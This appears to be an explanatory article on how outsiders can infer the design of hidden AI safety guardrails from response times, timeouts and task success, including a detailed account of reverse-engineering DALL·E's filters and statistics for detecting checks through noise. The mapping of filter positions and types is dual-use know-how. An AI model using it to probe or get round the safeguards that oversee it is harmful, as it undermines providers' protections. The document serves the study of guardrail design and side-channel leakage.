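# What response times, timeouts and task outcomes reveal about a hidden AI safety filter

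## Guardrails and what an outsider can observe

A guardrail is a component, separate from the main AI model, that inspects inputs, outputs or proposed actions and allows or blocks them. Companies put guardrails around chat assistants, image generators and AI agents (systems in which a language model takes actions, such as running code or sending email) to prevent misuse and accidents. Even with no guardrail present, the main model may refuse a request because its developer trained it to, which is called a model refusal.

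Many providers keep the details of their guardrails private because someone who knows a filter's design can look for its gaps. But any user can measure how long the service takes to respond and see whether a request times out or a task succeeds. How much users can learn from these observations depends partly on where the guardrail sits and what kind of program it is.

### The path of a request

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, publishes the steps that guardrails follow in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The guardrail first checks the user's input against all the customer's configured policies in parallel, to save time. If it intervenes, the user receives a fixed blocked message and the service discards the model's run. Otherwise, the guardrail checks the model's answer before the user receives it.

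*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a paper on detecting harm from a model's internal states, writes the waiting time for this arrangement as a sum:

total time = prompt filter + main model + response filter + 2 × network time

The steps run one after another because the response filter needs a finished answer and the user gets nothing until both filters are done. If the prompt filter blocks a request and the service stops there, the model and the response filter add nothing to the response time. This early exit can save a lot of time. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a model for security monitoring behind NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit whose default checks are themselves calls to a language model. A request that the input check blocked needed one call and took about half a second, while a request that passed needed three calls in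 a row and took about 10 to 15 seconds.

The sum fits some services less well. Many stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. The AI Gateway from the software company Redpanda holds each batch of streamed text until the guardrail allows it. If the guardrail blocks a batch, the stream ends with a blocked message, and the text already delivered stays on the user's screen. The point where the answer stops is then also a clue. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that reads the answer in batches while the model is still writing, so much of its work can overlap with the model's. Some checks may not delay the response at all, in which case timing it will not reveal them. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about possible violations, asynchronously to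 limit latency (the time from sending a request to receiving the response).

Agents add a check before each action. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that slow guardrails down, describes the general form. The guardrail receives the agent's history and proposed action, then returns a verdict. If the verdict is "allow", the agent acts. If it is "block", the agent halts or makes a new plan. Anthropic describes a version with two parts. One scans what tools return and adds a warning if the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The other judges each action before it executes. A task with forty actions therefore requires forty verdicts, each of which can delay the task.

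Such checks are becoming common. Anthropic said in an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check of each action would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports misalignment monitoring on all tool-using work in the model's external deployment, which uses significant compute. However much compute such monitoring uses, it adds latency only if the agent has to wait for it.

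### Three kinds of guardrail

Zhou and colleagues sort guardrails into fixed rules, trained classifiers and language models that reason before they give a verdict.

A rule-based guardrail extracts features such as keywords, tool names or permissions and compares them with handwritten conditions. This is ordinary string matching and takes almost no time.

A classifier is a trained model that scores text for harm, and the guardrail blocks any text that scores above a threshold. The classifier's running time depends mainly on its size and the length of the text, and hardly at all on the text's meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's first system of this type, measures the work in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and produces one token. The output classifier reads the whole answer and produces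 no tokens because it gives its score directly.

A reasoning guardrail writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. Language models produce text one token at a time, so a longer analysis takes more time, and its length depends on the content under review. To estimate how much compute such classifiers would use, *Constitutional Classifiers* had to average across 1,000 sampled exchanges from real traffic.

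*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports running times for guardrails on language-model agents that plan and carry out household tasks in a simulator. The times exclude the planner and the simulator. AgentSpec, which uses only rules, took 0.00 seconds per task. Two fine-tuned models, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds, depending on the set-up. MADRA, in which several language-model agents debate each instruction, took 9.72 seconds.

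The two remaining guardrails in that comparison make it hard to infer a guardrail's type from its response time. RoboGuard and RoboSafe both count as rule-based, yet they took 7.59 and 22.81 seconds, because RoboGuard uses a language model to adapt its rules to each scene and RoboSafe uses one to reason about every action. A long delay therefore suggests that the guardrail uses a language model, but not whether the model is applying rules it was given or judging freely. Delays of around a second are also ambiguous. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites measurements of different guard models that range from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn, and brief reasoning could fall within the same range.

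Providers also combine the types in a cascade, where a check that takes little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that needs more. In one version of Anthropic's system, Cunningham and colleagues sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic's check on agent actions starts with a filter that produces a single token, yes or no, and adds written reasoning only if that filter flags something. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, and sends uncertain cases, those scoring between two thresholds, to a language model that needs more compute.

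In a cascade, the running time depends on how suspicious the request is rated by the quick first check. If an action goes through after an unusual pause, the first stage may have flagged it and the second cleared it. An outsider who could reliably spot such pauses would learn more than the verdict alone reveals, because they could tell which allowed requests came close to being blocked.

### Black-box access and side channels

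An outsider with black-box access can send requests and observe responses but cannot see weights, prompts, scores or logs. Anything they learn from timing comes through a side channel, which leaks information through a system's behavior rather than its intended output.

The idea comes from cryptography, where Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that the time a computer takes to use a secret key can reveal the key. Many encryption schemes raise a number to a secret power by working through the key's binary digits, and in the simplest version each 1 requires one more multiplication than a 0. The attacker guesses the digits one at a time. For each guess, the attacker subtracts the time the guessed step should have taken from each of a large set of measurements and checks how much the remainders vary. The remainders vary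 less after a correct guess and more after a wrong one. In a test with 250 timings per guess, the correct guess left less variation than the wrong one in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons.

Kocher assumed that the attacker knew the target system's design, and added in passing that it "could probably be inferred from timing information". A hidden guardrail's design is secret, so the main question is whether an outsider can infer it from timing.

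In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), Brumley and Boneh showed that timing attacks work against ordinary servers. For some years, people had generally believed that the machine's other work would drown out the signal. Brumley and Boneh extracted private keys from a web server in another building, with three routers in between. A 1024-bit key took about a million queries and two hours. Unlike earlier attacks through power use or electromagnetic radiation, theirs needed no special equipment or physical access to the machine.

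A guardrail's effect on timing is easier to detect than the differences Kocher measured, but harder to interpret. Kocher worked with multiplications that took about 1,168 microseconds each and typically varied by 12 microseconds, whereas an early exit can change a response time by several seconds. Kocher's attacker, however, could calculate how long each step should take, and could detect an earlier wrong guess because the later measurements stopped making sense. Someone timing a secret guardrail has no copy of it to calculate from, and quite different designs can produce the same delays.

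### Latency, timeouts and task success

Zhou and colleagues define a threat model, meaning what an attacker can do, know and see, for an agent behind a reasoning guardrail. The attacker can place text where the agent may later read it, such as on a web page or in a public code repository. Once the system is live, the attacker can observe only request latency, timeouts, and whether the guarded action eventually succeeds. The attacker cannot see the guardrail's weights, architecture or prompt, the agent's instructions or internal state, or the token probabilities. The attacker also cannot change the provider's guardrail settings or make the agent visit a particular page.

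This is an assumption about what leaks, not a measurement of how much. The attacker in that study wants to exhaust the guardrail's computing resources and prepares offline against a substitute guardrail whose full output is visible, so the attack's success is not evidence that latency or timeouts reveal a guardrail's design. What an outsider can observe also depends on their access. A customer who sends requests directly can time each one, while a stranger who has planted text on a web page may see little more than whether the agent did something afterwards.

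Still, the three signals could in principle disclose quite a lot. Each also has innocent explanations.

| Property of the guardrail | Observation that bears on it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Responses take longer than the main model alone should need | A slower model or a busy server |
| Position | Blocked requests end well before, or only after, the time a full answer takes | A short refusal by the main model |
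| Type | The added delay is near zero, steady, or varies with the content | A cascade, or a language model applying rules |
| Verdict | The guarded action does not happen | A model refusal, a broken tool, a mistake by the agent |
| Failure rule | After a timeout the action goes ahead (fail-open) or does not (fail-closed) | A timeout elsewhere in the service |

Task success is the weakest of the three signals when judged from a single request. In Wang and colleagues' household simulator, an agent running on GPT-4o with no guardrail completed only 64.77% of safe tasks, so more than a third of harmless requests failed anyway. Completion rates easily reveal a guardrail only if it blocks many safe tasks. With AgentSpec added, the rate was 63.76%, a difference an outsider would struggle to notice, whereas RoboSafe blocked 91% of safe instructions and reduced the rate to 11.33%.

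A task's success doesn't prove that the filter allowed every action. RoboGuard and RoboSafe can make the agent replan after a violation, and Anthropic describes Claude looking for another route when the automated check blocks a risky action. In both cases the task may still succeed, and an outsider would see little sign of the block except the extra time.

Real services often reveal more than these three signals. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), a paper about shared memory in AI services, lists what an ordinary customer can see of their own requests: the time and content of each piece of output, usage counts, status codes, headers and billing records. An error code for blocked content, or a stock phrase that differs from the model's normal refusals, reveals the filter's verdict without any timing. Some providers also publish how their guardrails behave. Redpanda's documentation,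 for example, states that its gateway rejects a request if it cannot complete a guardrail evaluation. Latency, timeouts and task success matter most where the provider has made its replies uniform, or where the outsider sees an agent's behaviour but not its messages.

### Attacks on users' privacy

Most published timing attacks on language models are after something else, the private data of other users. They fall into two groups.

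Some timing attacks exploit shared caches. A service may store intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second response starts sooner. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, used this to work out other people's prompts with only black-box access. They could tell whether a single token was in the cache with 99% accuracy. Commercial services now generally restrict each cache to one organization, workspace or account, and Sun and Xiao say this kind of separation closes the channel. They also found that disguising only the faster response does not work, because every request waiting behind it also speeds up.

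The other group eavesdrops on network traffic. Encryption hides the words of a streamed answer but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained classifiers on such traffic from 28 models to detect conversations about one sensitive topic, money laundering. The classifiers' scores were near-perfect for 17 of the models. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges. They identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models was answering, and with 76.7% accuracy which of six categories the prompt belonged to.

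In all of these attacks, the victim is a person or business whose prompts leak. With a hidden guardrail, outsiders time their own requests to learn the provider's secret. Giving each account a separate cache doesn't prevent this, because the filter's delay is part of the outsider's own response time.

The high accuracy figures do not carry over to guardrails either. McDonald and Bar Or, like Pouryousef and colleagues, trained their classifiers on traffic they had generated themselves, so they knew the right label for every example. An outsider facing a secret filter can collect as many timings as the service permits, but has no labels showing which filter, if any, produced them.

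## How response time shows where a request was stopped

Even without labels, an outsider knows how long each request took and whether it went through. If a service runs its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first block, as many do, the response time of a blocked request often shows whether the block came before or after the slowest step, which is usually running the main model.

### The sum behind a response time

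The formula from *Safety Beyond the Interface* describes a request that passes every check. A more general version adds the time spent waiting in a queue and stops counting at the stage where the request ends. For a request that ends at stage k, the response time is:

T(k) = N + Q + t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ

Here N is the round-trip network delay, Q is the wait in the queue, and each t is the time one stage takes.

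Outsiders learn most by comparing groups of requests. Suppose one group of blocked requests ends at stage 1 and another at stage 3. Both groups cross the same network and wait in the same queue, so N and Q cancel out on average, and the difference between the two averages is t₂ + t₃. The outsider can calculate this without knowing how fast the network is or what the stages do. N and Q don't cancel if the groups were sent under different conditions, such as one at night and the other at a busy hour. A busy main model may also have its own queue, which only requests that reach the model join, so the wait looks like part of the model's running time.

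Random variation doesn't cancel in the same way. If the stages vary independently, their variances add up, so response times vary more for requests that end later. A short check is therefore much harder to detect if it runs after a slow, erratic model than if it runs before it.

### A worked example

A hypothetical service has four stages. A rule check takes 10 milliseconds (ms), a classifier takes 90 ms, the generator (the main model that writes the answer or draws the image) takes 6 seconds, and an output check takes 300 ms. The network and the queue together add 200 ms.

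| Where the request ends | Sum in ms | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the rule check | 200 + 10 | 0.21 s |
| Blocked by the classifier | 200 + 10 + 90 | 0.30 s |
| Blocked by the output check | 200 + 10 + 90 + 6,000 + 300 | 6.60 s |
| Accepted | 200 + 10 + 90 + 6,000 + 300 | 6.60 s |

The rejections form three clusters by response time, two close together and the third more than six seconds later. An accepted answer takes as long as one that the output check blocks, because both go through all four stages. An outsider can therefore infer that a rejection taking about as long as an accepted request probably came after generation, and that one taking a small fraction of that time almost certainly came before it.

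The two early clusters are harder to separate. If the network and queue delay varies with a standard deviation of 30 ms and nothing else varies, a dividing line halfway between the clusters puts about 7% of requests on the wrong side. If the standard deviation is 100 ms, about a third end up on the wrong side and the two clusters look like one. The six-second gap remains visible in both cases.

The number of clusters also doesn't reliably indicate the number of checks. Two checks that finish at similar times share a cluster, and a check that never blocks any of the outsider's requests produces no cluster. Rejections unrelated to safety, such as those for sending too many requests in a minute, can form their own clusters.

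The invented timings are realistic for a text service. *Protect* (2025), which describes a guardrail for businesses, reports a median time to verdict of 65 ms for text and 107 ms for images. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets a target of 90% of calls to each guardrail model finishing within 100 ms. This is feasible partly because about 93% of the guardrail's input is the same text every time, mostly instructions and policy. The service can process that part once and reuse the result, so the delay depends mainly on the shorter text that changes.

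Larger guard models are slower. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) lists typical average times of 200 to 600 ms for guard language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 45 to 90 ms for probes that read the main model's internal state. A probe can block a request early, but only after the request has reached the front of the main model's queue and the model has read the prompt.

The order of the stages is also realistic. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a design for systems in which vehicles exchange messages with their surroundings, puts rule and classifier checks before the language model and several judges after it. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant for questions about university policy that refuses prohibited queries with a template before it looks up any documents. A second guardrail reviews the draft answer, rejecting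 major violations and automatically correcting minor ones. A request can therefore succeed even after a late check finds a violation in the draft, and its response time includes any time the correction takes.

### Checks that run beside or after the generator

Some services start a check and the generator at the same time. If the invented service ran its classifier alongside the generator, accepted answers would take 6.51 seconds instead of 6.60, because the classifier would finish long before the generator and add no delay. The timing of rejections depends on whether the service cancels the generator when the classifier blocks a request. If it cancels immediately, the rejection still arrives after 0.30 seconds, and the outsider sees the same early cluster as before. If it lets the generator finish, the rejection arrives after 6.21 seconds, only 0.3 seconds sooner than an accepted answer.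 That difference would be easily hidden if the generator's running time varied by a second from one request to the next.

Checks can also run in parallel, as AWS's do. If a guardrail waits for every check to finish before it replies, its response time is the same whichever check blocked the request. A guardrail that replies as soon as any check blocks the request responds sooner when a fast check does so, and its response time therefore reveals more about which check was responsible.

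OpenAI offers developers an option that makes response time even less informative. It returns moderation scores for the input and output along with the generated text, and the model generates normally whatever the scores are. The developer's application then decides whether to show the answer, so its users would wait for the whole answer to be generated either way.

With streaming, an outsider can record when the first text appears, when each later piece arrives and when the stream stops. Suppose a text model writes 50 tokens a second and a gateway releases them in batches of 100. Each batch takes two seconds to write, so if the stream ends about six seconds after writing began, the guardrail probably blocked the third batch. The user could also see this on the screen, where the text ends after the second batch. Timing is more useful for studying the delay before any text appears, which covers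 checking the input, writing the first batch and checking that batch. Steady pauses between batches would suggest that the generator waits for each check to finish. If it keeps writing during the checks, the pauses shrink or vanish.

Streaming inside the guardrail can also hide what type of guardrail it is. *Protect* uses a model that gives a verdict and then explains it. The gateway acts on the verdict at once, while the model is still writing the explanation, which goes to a log. To an outsider, this guardrail therefore looks about as fast as a plain classifier.

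Timing is least useful when every filter runs after generation. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) cite a competition in which 163 teams built and attacked defenses meant to keep a language model from revealing a secret. All the filters ran on finished output, so every request had already gone through the slow generation step before the first filter checked it. The researchers conclude that response times would not help anyone work out such a design.

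In principle, response time could still show which of two consecutive output filters blocked an answer, because a block at the first saves the running time of the second. But this difference is small compared with the variation in the generator's own running time. The attack in *Time Will Tell* (2024) relies on the fact that a language model takes longer to respond when it writes more tokens, and an outsider usually can't see how long a withheld answer was. The time per token can also depend on the text. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes this for speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by drafting several tokens at once and keeping only some of them, with the number kept depending on the content.

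### DALL·E 2: two early exits

Villa and colleagues carried out the main published study of this kind on a commercial service. They timed OpenAI's image generators DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, and believe they were the first to use response times to reverse-engineer the filters around an image model. Image generators suit the method because generating a picture takes many seconds, while checking a prompt can take a fraction of a second. The researchers could not see inside either system, so they started from a general diagram of where such services place filters, then used the timings and other tests to decide which of those places had filters in OpenAI's systems.

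With DALL·E 2 they looked for a blocklist, a list of forbidden words that a program matches exactly. They chose 25 words that the service rejected, including the names of political leaders, and paired each with a slightly altered spelling. They alternated between the two spellings, so that a brief spell of heavy traffic would affect both, and took the median response time for each. (The paper gives a total of 100 requests, which does not fit its description of 25 pairs with five requests per pair.)

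DALL·E 2 rejected all the original words within 0.25 seconds. It also rejected all the altered ones, but took more than 0.25 seconds each time, and those times varied much more. The difference in response time was statistically significant (t(48) = -8.31, p < 0.001).

The timings show only that rejections came at two different speeds. The spelling comparison makes a blocklist likely, because a small spelling change affects exact matching much more than it affects most other filters. A cache of recent rejections could also produce fast replies, but the researchers repeated both spellings, so a cache should have sped up both.

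Villa and colleagues say they cannot determine how the second filter worked. They suggest that it compared the prompt with known harmful content using CLIP, a model that turns text and images into lists of numbers so that related items end up close together. This takes more computation than matching words, which would fit the slower and more variable response times, but a small trained classifier would fit them too.

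OpenAI's public statements support part of this. The company said DALL·E 2 would not generate images if its filters flagged the text prompt, so a flagged prompt would end the request early. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) mentions blocklists informed by earlier work on DALL·E 2.

### DALL·E 3: a slower start and a late rise

DALL·E 3 added a language model that rewrote each prompt in more detail before the image model drew the image. Villa and colleagues sent it a large set of prompts and their translations into many languages through OpenAI's API. Across 3,329 requests, most rejections came within 5 seconds. Rejections also rose slightly near 12.5 seconds, a little later than the most common time for an accepted image.

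The fastest DALL·E 3 rejection took about 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. The gap is unlikely to come from too few tries, because there were 4,001 DALL·E 3 requests and only 274 DALL·E 2 requests.

The paper offers two possible explanations for DALL·E 3's longer minimum response time. Either DALL·E 3 rewrote the prompt before any filter ran, or its first filter was much slower than DALL·E 2's. The paper favors the first explanation, partly because DALL·E 3 sometimes rejected a prompt and later accepted the identical prompt, or the reverse. A language model could cause this by rewriting the prompt slightly differently each time. It could also do so by refusing only some of the time, in which case the rewriting step would itself be a filter.

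Villa and colleagues infer from the late rise that a filter examined the finished image. The rise is small and could include ordinary failures, but its timing matches that of an output check under the additive model. The system card says OpenAI had classifiers that could block an image after DALL·E 3 had generated it.

The size of a cluster depends heavily on which prompts the outsider sends. A late cluster can be small because few prompts reach the late filter. OpenAI tested 500 prompts meant to draw out pictures of famous people without naming them, and ChatGPT rejected 33.8% while the image component rejected 29.0%, according to The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*. Those prompts would have produced nearly as many late rejections as early ones.

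According to the system card, when a classifier found a sexually suggestive image, the system could also send the prompt back to DALL·E 3 with a setting that steered it away from such content. The user might then receive an acceptable image after two rounds of generation. An unusually slow success could mean that a filter had caught the first attempt, or that the servers were busy.

### What the ChatGPT interface added

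Villa and colleagues got their most precise timings from a leak. When a user asked ChatGPT for a picture, OpenAI's servers sent the rewritten prompt to the browser as the language model wrote it, although the page never displayed it. The browser also received internal error messages. This let them time the rewriting and the drawing separately, which ordinary black-box access would not have allowed. They reported the leak to OpenAI in October 2024.

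The first step was to collect normal timings from 362 runs with harmless descriptions of everyday scenes. A cutoff of 4.8 seconds separated prompt revision from image generation with an F1 score of 0.99, misclassifying only five prompt revisions. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a score of 1 is perfect.

The paper doesn't make clear whether 4.8 seconds is the length of a stage or the time since the request began. The researchers started a second timer when the rewriting ended, which suggests they were comparing the lengths of the two stages. If so, a rejection must also be timed from the end of the rewriting for the 4.8-second cutoff to show whether it came too soon for a finished image.

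Villa and colleagues then applied the line to 40 errors of three types:

- "Rate limit" errors, for sending requests too quickly, all came before it.
- "Content policy" errors mostly fell on the early side, and the researchers attribute them to a text filter.
- "Issue" errors all came after it, and the researchers attribute them to an image filter.

The rate-limit errors are a useful test of the method because a service has little reason to generate an image before checking whether the user is over the limit. They also show that a fast rejection does not always come from a safety filter. The third attribution is the least certain because, for those errors, ChatGPT received an internal message that DALL·E had experienced an error while generating images, and a real failure at that stage would occur just as late.

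The split was also specific to one set-up. The 362 runs used the language model GPT-4o, and the researchers took another 117 measurements with GPT-4 to compare the timings. Replacing the model that rewrites the prompts can change where the split falls, even if every filter stays the same. Villa and colleagues suggest that an outsider could make a rougher estimate without the leaked data, but they did not test this.

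### The architecture they inferred

Villa and colleagues combined all this evidence into a diagram with filters at four points. The diagram can be partly checked against the list of DALL·E 3's safeguards that OpenAI published in 2023.

| Inferred filter | Main evidence | OpenAI's list for DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that refuses or softens the prompt (DALL·E 3 only) | Slower fastest rejection, changing verdicts, milder wording in rewritten prompts | ChatGPT refusals and prompt transformations |
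| Text filter | Early rejections in both systems | Input classifiers and blocklists |
| Comparison with known harmful content, using CLIP | Later rejection of altered spellings in DALL·E 2 | Not listed |
| Image filter | Small late rise, late "issue" errors | Image output classifiers |

The match is good, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the researchers used OpenAI's system cards, along with earlier studies, to suggest what each filter did. OpenAI's list had already disclosed most of these safeguards. The timings mainly added evidence about their order and about which rejections came from the start of the process and which from the end.

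Villa and colleagues also compared the two systems without using timing, by giving both the same 84 prompts. DALL·E 2 rejected 8 that DALL·E 3 accepted, and DALL·E 3 rejected 11 that DALL·E 2 accepted. They then took 100 of the most problematic prompts that DALL·E 3 had rewritten and accepted, and DALL·E 2 rejected 23 of them. They conclude from these results that the two systems filtered differently.

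OpenAI lists its Moderation API, a public tool that scores text for harm, among the classifiers it applied to ChatGPT messages. Villa and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 accepted 19 prompts that this tool flagged, and concluded that the tool did not appear to influence rejections. That conclusion goes too far, because a filter that used the same tool with a more lenient threshold would also have accepted some flagged prompts. OpenAI also warns in the system card that the API and ChatGPT sometimes had different safeguards, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

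### The systems that replaced DALL·E

Both models measured here have since been retired. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* gave May 12, 2026 as their API shutdown date, and Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI removed them that day. ChatGPT now generates images with a newer series called ChatGPT Images.

OpenAI publishes the order of the checks for the new series, making public much of what Villa and colleagues had to infer. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, classifiers can refuse a request before it reaches the image system. A safety model trained to reason about content policies then checks the text and any uploaded images, and later checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the same order, except that the first check now uses a language model. A request can therefore stop at three points, two before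 the picture exists and one after. If the safety model writes out its reasoning before each decision, its running time will vary with the content and blur the response-time clusters.

The card for Images 2.0 can also be used to estimate the sizes of the early and late clusters. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images and tested which of the resulting violations each layer would catch. In the standard mode, the prompt layer or the image layer caught 658 violating images, and the prompt layer alone would have caught 529. If the live service stops at the first block, the other 129, about 20%, would be late rejections. In the mode where the model reasons before drawing, the same calculation gives 184 late rejections out of 406, or about 45%. The estimate covers only prompts that produced a violating image, so it leaves out any harmless requests that the prompt layer would have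 blocked by mistake.

The old thresholds would not work on the current model. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that Images 2.6 is 50% faster than its predecessor and that its quicker version can produce a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. Developers can also set how much planning the model does before it draws. They can keep that setting fixed while measuring, but the timings would not carry over to other settings. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for the preceding version, Images 2.5, developers can call the image model directly or have a language model call it. The second route adds a stage before drawing begins, which also affects response time.

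Some error messages include the stage at which the request was stopped, so timing is unnecessary. *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error from the model gpt-image-2 that gives the moderation stage as "output" and names the category of violation.

No published study appears to have repeated the DALL·E measurements on these newer image models, or to have mapped a commercial text service's filters from outside in the same way. The closest evidence for text comes from people who could see the stages because they built the systems. One such system is the security-monitoring proxy behind NeMo Guardrails. The difference in response time between its blocked and answered requests was large enough to detect from outside, but an outsider would still have to work out which stage caused it.

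## How many measurements it takes to see through noise

The number of requests an outsider needs depends on how large the timing difference is compared with the noise. A gap of about ten seconds, like the one in that proxy, is noticeable after a handful of requests. A classifier that adds 90 ms is much harder to detect in a service whose response times vary by several seconds. Repeating the measurements only helps if the noise affects both groups of requests alike.

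### Where the variation comes from

Response times from commercial language models can vary widely. Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, sent the same question to several models once an hour for five days in July 2025. Llama-3.1-405B, served by Together AI, took between 6.5 and 449.9 seconds. The standard deviation was 3.7% of the mean for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 37% for GPT-4o and 135% for Llama-3.1-70B. The variation also depended on the client's location, with the figure for Llama-3.1-70B falling from 135% in Wisconsin to 43% in South Carolina.

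Network jitter, the random variation in how long data takes to cross the internet, causes only part of this variation. *Time Will Tell* reports that network delay to GPT-4o varied by roughly 30%, excluding outliers, while the time per token could more than double. Other customers' requests probably cause much of the variation in time per token. Requests queue when a server is busy, and servers process many requests together in batches, which can slow each one down. In tests with bursts of requests, *Late but Valuable* (2026) found that the wait before processing grew from 0.1 to 5.8 seconds and the time per token rose from 27–30 ms to 42–70 ms. A 200-token answer takes 6 seconds at 30 ms per token and 14 seconds at 70 ms.

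Response time also depends on the request, partly because longer answers usually take longer. In *Time Will Tell*, the correlation between the number of output tokens and response time was at least 0.987 on the researchers' own machines, but only 0.37 for GPT-4o. Prompt caching speeds up a request that begins the same way as a recent one.

Speculative decoding is fastest on predictable text. Carlini and Nasr (2024) tested this method and several similar ones on open-source systems in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*. They asked for 150 tokens each time so that the length of the response would not reveal the prompt. After timing each of two prompts 100 times, they could nearly always tell which one a user had sent. Two prompts can therefore differ in speed even if no filter treats them differently.

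### What repetition removes

If single response times have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent ones has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so sending four times as many requests halves the error.

Taking more measurements reduces random noise but not bias. If the answers in one group are 20 tokens longer, at 30 ms per token, that group's average response time will stay 0.6 seconds higher however many requests the outsider sends. If the outsider attributes the difference to a filter, a larger sample will make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

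| Source of variation | Does it average out? |
|---|---|
| Network jitter | Yes, if both groups use the same connection over the same period |
| Server load and queues | Yes, if the outsider mixes the two groups together; otherwise one group may get the busy hours |
| Batching | Yes, on the same condition |
| Prompt caching | No, if one group repeats earlier text more than the other |
| Speculative decoding | No, if one group's answers are easier to predict |
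| Response length | No, if one group gets longer answers |

The biases in the lower half of the table are a particular problem for someone studying a filter, because they usually have to compare prompts that the service blocks with different prompts that it allows. For example, a short refusal by the main model can look like an early exit.

### Medians, low percentiles and interleaved requests

*Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* (Crosby, Riedi and Wallach, 2007) measured how well an outsider can remove network noise. In tens of millions of trials, a client set exactly how long a server paused before replying, so the researchers knew the true processing time behind every measurement. Most response times fell near the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones, so the distribution was far from a bell curve. A few very slow replies can distort an average but have little effect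 on a median, which depends only on the middle of the sample.

Crosby and colleagues found that low percentiles, often around the first to the tenth, were more accurate than either the minimum or the median. Network equipment can add delay but never remove it, which is a reason to use the minimum, but the minimum had several times the error of the best low percentile, perhaps because it rests on a single unusual measurement. With 1,000 measurements, they could reliably detect differences as small as 30 microseconds over the internet and 200 nanoseconds on a local network. A check that takes 50 ms is more than a thousand times longer than 30 microseconds, so the network alone is unlikely to hide it.

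Their server did a fixed amount of work for each request, but a language model does not, so its fastest responses may be the shortest answers or those that used a cache. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the response times for one prompt sent 25 times in a row to text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into numbers. Six responses took 32 to 39 ms because the server had cached the prompt, so the minimum doesn't show how long ordinary processing takes. The slowest response took 280 ms, and the median, which does reflect ordinary processing, was 89 ms.

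Interleaving the two kinds of request corrects for a server that slows down halfway through the experiment, which no summary of this kind does. In the DALL·E 2 test, for example, the two spellings alternated. Crosby and colleagues put their trials in random order, which has the same effect. *Time Will Tell* describes a related method. The researchers sent extra requests every minute to track the current speed of GPT-4o and took the median over five minutes. On one of the five test days, this raised the success rate of their attack by about 6%.

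### The sample-size formula

Suppose an outsider times n requests in each of two groups. The times vary independently with standard deviation σ, and the true averages differ by Δ. The measured difference between the averages then has a standard error of:

SE = σ√(2/n)

A test at the 5% level reports a difference if the measured one is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the groups are really the same, this happens 5% of the time. The outsider also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For that, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. This gives:

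Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of requests needed in each group:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

If a filter adds 50 ms and response times have a standard deviation of 200 ms, the outsider needs about 251 requests per group. If an early exit saves 1 second and the standard deviation is 0.5 seconds, about 4 per group are enough. A sample that small also leaves the standard deviation uncertain, and a t-test, which allows for this, needs five or six per group.

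Because the formula uses the square of σ/Δ, halving the noise cuts the number of requests needed to about a quarter. Bian and colleagues tested OpenAI's priority processing, a more expensive tier. It cut GPT-4o's average response time from 9.39 to 5.08 seconds, and the standard deviation from about 2.4 to 0.8 seconds. By the formula, detecting a one-second difference would take about 94 requests per group on the default tier and 11 on the priority tier, so a provider that makes its service steadier can also make a filter easier to detect. Interleaving might reduce both numbers, since some of the variation came from changes over hours and days.

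### Why real latencies break the assumptions

The formula assumes that response times are independent and roughly normal. Averages of large samples are close to normal even if individual times are not, but a long tail can greatly increase σ.

If 1% of requests stall for an extra 10 seconds, the standard deviation rises from 0.2 to about 1 second, and detecting the same 50 ms difference in means takes about 6,460 requests per group instead of 251. Comparing medians takes more requests than comparing means when the data are normal, about 394 per group, but the stalls raise that number only to about 400.

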